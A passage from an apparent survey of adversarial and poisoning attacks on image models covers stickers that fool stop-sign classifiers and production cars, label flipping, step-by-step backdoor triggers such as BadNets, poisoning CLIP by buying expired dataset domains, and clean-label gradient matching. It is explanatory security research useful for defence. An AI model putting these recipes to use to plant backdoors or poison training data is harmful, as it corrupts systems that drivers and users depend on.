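The 100 photographs show how reliably one particular turtle works, but two objects provide little evidence of how often another would. The 200 simulated combinations are a better guide to that. Making an attack work across a wider range of views also generally requires a more visible perturbation.

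### Patches and eyeglass frames

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can use a patch, a printed picture that covers part of the scene. Unlike a universal perturbation, a patch replaces one small region completely and leaves the other pixels alone. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised one with a version of the same method:

maximise E[ log p(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

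The operator A pastes the patch p into image x at location l after a rotation or resizing t. The average covers images as well as views, so the patch has to work whatever else is in the picture. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because the network has learned to pick out the most conspicuous object in a photograph, since training photographs may contain several objects but have only one label each, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

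"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) describes patches made for five networks trained on ImageNet. Each patch size was tested on 400 images, with the patch at a random location, and the patches worked far better than a pasted photograph of a toaster. In a physical demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The paper gives no count of physical trials. The patch also had some effect on the phone app Demitasse, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

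Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, had earlier attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for another person. The main tests were white-box attacks, though the researchers also demonstrated black-box versions. Brown and colleagues note that each pair was made for one attacker's face and a fixed orientation. Eykholt and colleagues add that pose, distance and lighting varied little, so the results don't carry over easily to a moving camera.

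### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because the viewing conditions change so much. Their method, RP2, combines simulated changes of view with real photographs of signs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light. It minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*) ]

M is a mask that confines the perturbation δ to the places where the stickers will go, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph xᵢ. NPS is a "non-printability score", borrowed from the work on eyeglass frames. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies together the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce, so the product is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly.

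To position the stickers, the researchers first optimised the perturbation over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places. They then put the mask over those places and optimised again. They shaped some of the stickers like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing. Unlike a backdoor trigger, the stickers work without poisoned training data.

The researchers attacked two laboratory classifiers they had built, one for US signs and one for mostly German signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the stop sign as a chosen speed limit, 45 for the US classifier and 80 for the other.

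| Change to the sign | Classifier | From 15 positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | US | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

An 80% success rate over 15 positions is 12 successes. The method also worked on household objects. With a sticker on each object, Inception v3 labeled a microwave a "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug a "cash machine" in 10 of 14.

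However, the researchers had cropped every picture to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of pictures on the US classifier and 60% on the German one.

### Finding a sign in a whole scene

A car's camera photographs the whole street rather than a single cropped sign, so the software needs a detector to find the objects in the picture, draw a box around each and label them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that printed perturbations could fool a detector for long enough to matter.

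Researchers printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those perturbed with an iterated gradient attack. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference. The researchers also drove a car running a detector towards larger prints. The detector mistook one perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames but read it correctly in the rest, so a vote over the frames would have removed the mistake.

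But these attacks used the gradient at a single picture instead of averaging over views. YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few correct detections to prevent. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an example that worked in most viewing conditions. The turtle and the stickered stop signs soon showed that this was possible, at least against classifiers.

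In a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the stickered signs. Both detectors found those signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers argued that careful cropping had made the original attack easier. Cropping every sign to fill the same 32 × 32 image removes most of the variation in size and slant before the image reaches the classifier. A detector's boxes are inexact, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled within them, and the detector can also use the sign's surroundings.

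They were right about those particular signs, but detectors were also vulnerable. Within two months, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical objects that fooled both detectors, though only with large perturbations. Eykholt's group adapted its method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLO v2 missed the altered stop signs in over 85% of video frames in the laboratory. Outdoors, a poster fooled it in 72.5% of frames and stickers in 63.5%. *ShapeShifter* (2018) used expectation over transformation to attack Faster R-CNN.

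All these detectors were research models. The success rates are also the share of frames in which an attack worked, as they are in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) for its own attacks on a real stop sign. At a rate of 63.5%, the model still detected the sign in more than a third of the frames, and a car might need to detect it in only one.

### Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs. Later tests each covered one car model, until Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference.

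The four cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result belongs to which car. They tested hiding attacks, which aim to make a car miss a real sign, but did not test whether a car would mistake one sign for another.

They rebuilt three published attacks: RP2, SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*) and FTE (published by Jia and colleagues in 2022). They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, stuck the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove past them at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, and they ran each one three times.

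Only two combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of them used RP2, which had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time, so a product can be easier to fool than research models. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the way cars store detected signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Such a car needs to detect a sign only once to respond to it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the approach, while one that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

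If the approach is divided into m segments, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and fⱼ is the attack's success rate in segment j, then

success of hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

success of a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five segments and a success rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds in 3% of passes and a false sign in 97%. An average over frames would report 50% for both. The researchers applied their formulas to measurements on research detectors whose weights the attacker knew:

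| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Estimated success per pass |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

For SIB's false stop sign, the estimated success per pass was 87.6%.

Stored signs can't fully explain why the attacks failed, though. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. The formulas also treat the segments as independent, but a pattern that works at 20 metres is probably more likely to work at 15, so hiding may succeed more often than the formulas predict.

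The car-park tests may understate what hiding attacks could do on a road because the car was moving slowly. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 at 30 mph. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of one-second segments, the formula gives a success rate of about 10% at 5 mph and about two thirds at 30 mph.

A later experiment supports the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested an attack called DiffSign on two production cars, with ten passes for each scenario. In 97% of passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign, as the attacker intended. After each pass, the researchers moved the car away to clear its memory of the sign. They counted what the car recognised, so the result does not show that either car would have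 braked.

This test, published in November 2025, appears to be the latest on production cars, with none yet from 2026. In laboratory work, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) photographed sign patches printed on A4 paper and tested them on research classifiers. A survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Safety in Embodied AI*, lists 14 physical attacks on camera-based systems but gives real-world data as the test material for only four. That understates the physical testing, since the survey names only image collections for Eykholt's stop signs, which were also tested physically. Researchers staged all the successful attacks on production cars, so these are not evidence that anyone has used such a sign against other drivers.

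## Poisoning with false labels: flipped labels and backdoor triggers

In label flipping, an attacker with access to the training data can teach a model to make mistakes by changing only the labels. An attacker who also adds a trigger to the mislabelled pictures can plant a backdoor.

### Flipped labels

Label flipping gives some training images wrong labels but leaves the images unchanged. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), attackers flip labels at random to lower accuracy on all classes, or choose specific flips to cause mistakes on one class.

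Random flips do moderate damage to simple classifiers. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 MNIST digits. The accuracy of logistic regression on clean test digits fell from 90.1% to 87.7%, 85.9% and 83.0%. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost at most 0.75 percentage points.

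Deep networks can cope with far more random noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks reached over 90% accuracy on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and over 85% on CIFAR-10 with 10 for every correctly labelled one. On ImageNet, with 5 for every correctly labelled one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

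Simple counting explains much of this. If 100 random labels are spread evenly over ten classes, each class gets about 10. The one true label brings the correct class to about 11, so a network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will still be right. However, these experiments added random labels to a fixed set of correct ones, while each label an attacker flips also removes a correct one.

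Label flips are more harmful when concentrated, because fewer are needed to make a wrong label as common as the correct one. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. If an attacker spreads flips evenly over the nine wrong labels, the correct label stays the most common until 45,000 labels, or 90%, are wrong. An attacker who only wants trucks labelled as cars can make "car" as common as "truck" among the truck pictures by relabelling 2,500 of them, or 5% of the training data.

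*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which networks fitted randomly corrupted labels, and concludes that deep networks are highly susceptible to label flipping. This conclusion is too strong for random flips, because a network can memorise the false labels of its training pictures and still classify most new pictures correctly.

There is better evidence for chosen flips, though some of it doesn't come from images. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 "truck" labels to "car" made an acoustic classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. The flips were 0.5% of the training set but roughly a sixth of its trucks, since trucks made up only about 3% of the set. If the classifier simply followed the majority label, the attack would have required flipping half of the trucks.

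Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper points out that errors on a class that makes up a share β of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most β, so an attack on a rare class is easy to miss. But misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by up to 2.9 points. Either the clean classifier already missed many trucks, or other classes happened to improve.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reports smaller effects in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data. When labels were flipped from one class to another, the share of the attacked class's images that the model recognised usually fell by more than 6%. The effect on classes not involved in the flip was about a tenth as large.

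Choosing the best labels to flip is difficult. For a support vector machine, an attacker can label each image with its highest-scoring wrong class, but *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the best choice for a neural network is unclear. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) tried flipping the labels of the images closest to the average of the other class, and found that images made by a generative model did more damage. When these generated images made up 4% of the training data, the share of 3s misread as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rate rose only slightly.

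### A backdoor, step by step

Chosen flips cause mistakes on ordinary pictures, so an owner who checks accuracy class by class can find them. A backdoor escapes that check, because the owner's test set does not contain the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one as follows:

1. Pick a share of the training images at random.
2. Make a copy of each and stamp the trigger on it, for example a few bright pixels in a corner.
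3. Give the stamped copies the label the attacker wants.
4. Add them to the training set and train the network as usual.
5. Test the network on clean images, and then on images with the trigger.

Many later attacks replace the chosen images instead of adding copies. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, write the resulting training set as

D_poison = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ∉ I} ∪ {(x̃ᵢ, t) : i ∈ I}, with |I| = ρn

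Here n is the number of training images, ρ the poisoning rate, I the set of chosen images, x̃ᵢ the image with its trigger and t the attacker's label. For a patch p, x̃ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where the mask m is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere.

Gu and colleagues considered a company that sends its data to an outside firm for training and accepts the finished network if it does well on images the company kept back. A dishonest firm can therefore change the training settings as well as the data. In some runs, the researchers had to adjust the step size or batch size before training worked.

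The first attack targeted an MNIST network with an error rate of 0.5%. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. The single-pixel trigger was tested on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false label on at least 99.91% of triggered digits. In another version, the trigger made the network add one to every digit, so it labelled a 3 as a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered digits, and the error rate on clean digits was 0.48%.

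Stamped images making up 10% of the training set were enough to create the backdoor. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but caused more errors on clean digits. Some filters in the network's first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

### Traffic signs, and retraining for another country

Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector that finds US traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, and pasted them onto signs in the training images at about the size of a Post-it note. They labeled the stop signs that had triggers "speed limit".

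| Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy barely changed with the yellow square and the flower, so a company that checked only the average would have accepted those networks. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more, by 12 points with the bomb trigger, so checking each class might have raised suspicion.

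The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This demonstration used only one sign, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how often. The attacker could have chosen any object as the trigger, whereas the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues had to exploit what a network trained on clean data had already learned.

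Many people download a trained network and retrain it for a new task. To see whether a backdoor survives this, Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US network to sort Swedish signs into five classes. They used only clean Swedish pictures, kept the convolutional layers unchanged and trained the last three layers from scratch. The new network got 74.9% of clean signs right, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger sticker. A network retrained from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker itself accounted for only a small part of the drop. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, causing extra errors but not steering signs to one chosen label.

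The researchers strengthened the backdoor by finding the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplying their input weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below that of a network without the backdoor, while accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. An attacker who controls only the training data couldn't change the weights this way.

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found backdoors less durable. A few more passes of training on a small clean set disabled them without lowering the network's performance. The difference may be because Gu and colleagues left some layers unchanged. Truong and colleagues tested three architectures on CIFAR-10 and a collection of flower pictures. The attacks' success varied widely with the architecture, the trigger and the regularisation (the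 methods used to limit overfitting). Regularisation usually weakened the backdoor but sometimes strengthened it slightly.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

Khan and Abusaqer put flipped labels and backdoors through the same test. For the backdoor, they stamped a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and labelled these images as class 0. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. Each cell gives accuracy on clean test images, followed by the attack success rate:

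| Data and classifier | No poison | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 90.1% / 98.6% | 89.8% / 98.9% | 89.8% / 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 83.3% / 99.6% | 84.2% / 99.6% | 82.9% / 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.8% / 100% | 94.5% / 100% | 94.3% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 82.3% / 96.7% | 82.5% / 98.8% | 82.0% / 98.7% |
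| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 76.2% / 99.3% | 76.4% / 99.5% | 73.4% / 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 84.6% / 99.2% | 83.9% / 100% | 84.5% / 100% |

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels had lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by seven percentage points, but the backdoor lowered it by a quarter of a point. The random forest, which flipped labels had barely affected, learned the backdoor almost perfectly. Resistance to random label noise therefore does not protect a model against a trigger.

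The experiment used only 2,000 test images per collection and one random seed, so differences of a percentage point or less mean little. It did not include deep networks. The attack worked nearly every time even at the lowest poisoning rate tested, so the experiment does not show how little poison would have been enough.

Wang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates on deep networks. When 250 of CIFAR-10's training images (0.5%) carried a BadNets patch, a ResNet-18 gave the attacker's label to every test image with the patch. Accuracy on clean images was 91.3%, compared with 92.1% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

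### Making the trigger harder to see

A person looking through the training images may notice the same square in the corner of many of them. Later attacks use less visible triggers.

A blended trigger lays a second picture p faintly over the whole image x: x̃ = (1 − α)x + αp. With α = 0.1, a pixel value of 100 overlaid with a pattern value of 200 becomes 110. WaNet instead bends the image slightly, so that each pixel takes its colour from a point a short distance away, and this distance varies smoothly across the picture. SSBA adds faint noise that a program computes separately for each image, so no two triggers are alike. WaveAttack also makes a separate trigger for each image, and hides its changes in the finest details.

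Wang and colleagues compared several of these attacks on CIFAR-10, though not WaNet, along with their own method, DSA. The attack success rates, before any defence, were:

| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| SSBA | Noise fitted to each image | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
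| WaveAttack | Fine detail, optimised | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DSA | Noise fitted to each image, optimised | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

The first three rows show that less visible triggers lose more of their effectiveness at low poisoning rates. At 5% they all work, but at 0.5% the patch still works every time while SSBA works on fewer than half of the images. BppAttack, which slightly coarsens an image's colours, did worse still, with its success rate falling from 98.3% to 5.1%. Wang and colleagues ran the older attacks with their default settings, so some might do better if tuned for low rates. WaveAttack and DSA avoid most of the loss by optimising the trigger in advance, so a faint trigger can still work at low rates.

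DSA limits the change to 4/255 per colour value and chooses it with the help of a formula. Suppose a classifier learns the correct probabilities for the poisoned data. For an image x that does not belong to the attacker's class t, the probability it gives to t is

ρ·q(x) / [(1 − ρ)·p(x) + ρ·q(x)]

where p(x) is how densely clean images occur around x and q(x) is the same for triggered images. Take a poisoning rate of 1%. If the two densities are equal, the probability of the attacker's label is only 0.01. If clean images are a thousand times sparser there than triggered ones, it is 0.91. A trigger that moves images to places where clean images are rare therefore makes the attack succeed, and it also leaves the classifier's answers on clean images nearly unchanged.

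The attacker can't calculate these densities directly, so DSA trains one network to estimate their ratio and another to produce the triggers. It alternates between training the two because every change to the triggers also changes the ratio. This takes far more computation than stamping a patch, but the attacker does it beforehand and needs no control over the victim's training.

The placement also makes the backdoor harder to remove, since retraining on clean images corrects the network mainly where clean images are common. After one such defence, DSA still succeeded on 60–88% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, while no other attack exceeded 14%. The researchers claim an advantage of 50 to 85 percentage points over the next-best attack on all four datasets, but their results show a gap as small as 30 points on TinyImageNet.

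The label on the poisoned image is still false, however faint the trigger is. A reviewer who sees a ship labelled "airplane" will notice the mistake. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAGE* that poisoned images with correct labels pass inspections that would expose flipped labels.

### A backdoor made from labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduces FLIP, an attack that lets a dishonest annotator plant a backdoor by changing only labels. No training image contains the trigger. FLIP scores each clean image by how much relabelling it would help train the model to respond to the trigger later, and the attacker flips the labels of the highest-scoring images.

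The choice of images matters a lot. With a wave-like pattern as the trigger, flipping the labels FLIP chose worked much better than flipping random ones. Choosing images that already looked a little like the trigger worked about as well as choosing at random. Flipping a very large number of labels didn't make up for a poor choice, because clean accuracy then dropped quickly. A trigger of a few pixels was difficult to plant with labels alone.

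### Three pictures in three million

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned pictures, so they have no class labels to flip. Training moves the embedding of each picture towards that of its caption. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned such models by giving pictures false captions.

An attacker can make the model misclassify one particular photograph by adding copies of it to the training data with captions that mention the wrong object, such as "a photo of a kid playing with a basketball". The captions need to vary because, with a single caption, training could reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the photograph's, leaving the photograph's embedding correct. With many different captions, it is simpler to move the photograph's embedding.

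The researchers trained 32 models on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned pictures. With three poisoned pairs, or one in a million, a model gave the chosen photograph the attacker's label 40% of the time, from 1,000 possible labels. On a collection of 15 million pictures, 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time. This attack changes the answer for one photograph, which the attacker must already have when poisoning the data.

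A backdoor needs more poisoned examples because it has to work on any picture. Carlini and Terzis put a checkerboard patch of 16 × 16 pixels on 300 pictures, 0.01% of the collection, and captioned them as the target object. The attack succeeded about 50% of the time. In the poisoned model, pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures.

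The number of poisoned pictures mattered more than their share of the collection. A backdoor made from 300 pictures was about as strong in a collection of 3 million as in one of 50,000. A backdoor made from 75 pictures began to weaken once the collection passed a million. Larger models were also easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

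Later research on defences used more poisoned pictures. *CleanCLIP* (2023) describes backdoors created by poisoning 1,500 pictures in the same collection, about 0.05% of the total. The researchers had to assume that the copy they downloaded from the web was clean before they poisoned it.

### Buying a piece of the training data

Carlini and Terzis poisoned their own copy of the data, whereas *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigated how an outsider could poison everyone's copy.

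Collections such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M are lists of captions and web addresses of pictures, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pictures. Some of the domain names have since expired. Whoever buys one of these domains can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards receives the new picture with the old caption.

An attacker could have bought enough domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the pictures in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). A new collection is no safer, because compiling the list takes months. Domains costing less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of COYO-700M's pictures on the day it came out.

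The researchers bought six domains for each of ten collections and recorded who requested the pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none, and their server answered every request with an error message.

They also checked whether anyone had already used the method by searching for pictures that had changed on domains with new owners. They found no malicious case in Conceptual Captions or LAION-400M. For LAION-400M they had only stored embeddings to compare against, not the original pictures, so they might have missed a careful attacker.

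An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, whereas Carlini and Terzis had chosen theirs. To test whether this would stop the attack, the researchers picked addresses whose captions already mentioned the desired object. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP model on it. The model mislabeled the targeted photograph in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless photograph as unsafe and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from one model and ten target classes.

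Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections before publishing. Six collections, including LAION-400M but not COYO-700M, now come with a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program to check the codes and discard any picture that doesn't match.

The check blocks the attack but also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A more tolerant hash would keep the resized pictures, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash. Three other collections that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

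## Poisoning with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the training pictures, by so little that a careful reviewer would still give each one its existing label. Someone who buys an expired domain faces the same restriction, because they can replace a training picture but not its caption. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) imagine a security system that classifies luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe, and slightly alters a few training pictures. A person checks the whole training set and finds every label correct. The trained classifier does well in tests, but it labels the attacker's bag "safe".

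The attacker never alters the photograph of the bag, known as the target, and the training set doesn't contain it. The poison consists of other pictures, called bases, usually from the class that the attacker wants the classifier to assign to the target. Correct examples of one class can cause a mistake on a picture of something else because training depends on a picture's effect on the network, which may have little to do with what a person sees in it.

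### One optimisation inside another

The attacker chooses the changes δ to the poisoned pictures, and the victim then chooses the weights w by training on the result. For a target xₜ and a desired label y*, the attacker has to solve

minimise over δ: L(xₜ, y*; w(δ))

where w(δ) minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w)

Each δᵢ must stay within the budget, and it is zero for pictures the attacker doesn't control. An evasion attack needs only one backpropagation pass, but poisoned pixels affect the target only through the trained weights, so the attacker would have to backpropagate through the victim's entire training, which can take 100,000 steps. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or random order of images. Biggio and colleagues could solve the problem directly in 2012 because retraining a support vector machine on 100 images takes little computation.

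*MetaPoison* (2020) approximates the answer for deep networks by simulating only the next few training steps, and was the first clean-label attack to work on networks trained from scratch. It averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it needs nearly 8,900 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, and that poisoning ImageNet this way would take a graphics processor more than 500 days. Most other attacks replace the two-level problem with an easier one.

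### Feature collision

In 2018, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked networks that a developer adapts to a new task by retraining only the last layer. Let f(x) be the feature vector that enters that layer. From a target t and a base b, the attacker computes the poison

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's, the second keeps its pixels close to the base's, and β sets the balance between them. The resulting picture might look like a dog to a person but have almost the same features as one particular picture of a fish.

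The feature vectors are like dots on a sheet of paper, with dogs on the left, fish on the right and a straight line between them. The poison lies almost on top of the target, deep among the fish, but is labeled "dog". Retraining turns the line until the poison is on the dog side. The target ends up there too, because it isn't in the training set and so retraining doesn't penalize the model for misclassifying it.

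Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on Inception v3 with 900 training pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They targeted each of 1,099 test photographs in turn, adding one poison each time, and the attack always succeeded. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on the test photographs fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The task was unusually favourable to the attack because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every label, including the poison's.

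A single poison failed when the researchers retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network. The early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To keep them together, the researchers laid a faint copy of the target over each base, at 30% opacity, and used 50 poisons made from different bases. The network then labelled a chosen bird "dog" about 60% of the time. It labelled target airplanes "frog" 53% of the time when they were chosen at random, and 70% of the time when they were the 50 airplanes it classified with the least confidence. Like a blended trigger, the overlay can change pixel values by far more than the usual 8 levels. All these runs also started from trained weights, which is easier for the attacker than training from scratch.

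*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) introduces Convex Polytope, an attack designed to work on networks the attacker has not seen. It surrounds the target with several poisons, so that the target's feature vector is a weighted average of theirs. If a straight boundary puts all the poisons on the dog side, it must also put every weighted average of them there, including the target. On an unfamiliar network, the target may no longer lie exactly between the poisons, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

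### Matching the gradient

The attacker's job would be easy if they could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, because each training step would then push the weights towards the wrong answer. Geiping and colleagues imitate that push with correctly labelled pictures. They alter the poisons to minimise

1 − cos( ∇_w L(xₜ, y*; w), Σᵢ ∇_w L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w) )

The first gradient is the one the mislabelled target would produce, and the second is the sum of the gradients from the poisons. Suppose a network has two weights and the mislabelled target's gradient is (6, 8). Two poisons with gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 3) have a sum of (3, 4), which points in the same direction as (6, 8). Neither poison resembles the target, but training on both moves the weights in the direction the mislabelled target would.

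The attacker computes the gradients on one trained network whose weights stay fixed, runs 250 optimisation steps from each of eight random starts, and keeps the best result. Victims usually shift, crop and flip their training images at random, so the attack does the same to the poisons at every step. On CIFAR-10, the success rate against such a victim was 91.3% when the attack transformed the poisons this way and 32.5% when it did not.

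The victim's weights start at random and pass through many values the attacker never saw. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss for the wrong label falls at every training step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The proof assumes this alignment, which they checked on a ResNet-18. With poisoned data, the alignment stayed positive throughout training, whereas ordinary data pushed the target away from the wrong label.

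On ImageNet, they altered 0.05% of the training pictures, or about 600, by at most 8 levels per colour value. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. Making the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with changes of up to 32 levels, to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model whose design the user can't see. The attacker's label came first in one of five runs and among the top five answers in all of them.

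They compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned:

| Attack | Six-layer network, budget 32/255 | ResNet-18, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.3% |

Bullseye Polytope, a later attack related to Convex Polytope, is designed to place the target at the centre of the poisons. Bullseye Polytope and feature collision both rely on features that change when a network is trained from scratch, and they almost never worked on the deeper network. Each of these averages comes from only ten targets, with eight newly trained networks per target.

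### Backdoors with correct labels

The obvious clean-label version of BadNets stamps the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried this on CIFAR-10 and found it barely works. Even when they stamped a quarter of a class (1,250 images), the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. Because the network can recognise a bird from the rest of the picture, training does little to make it associate the corner pattern with "bird".

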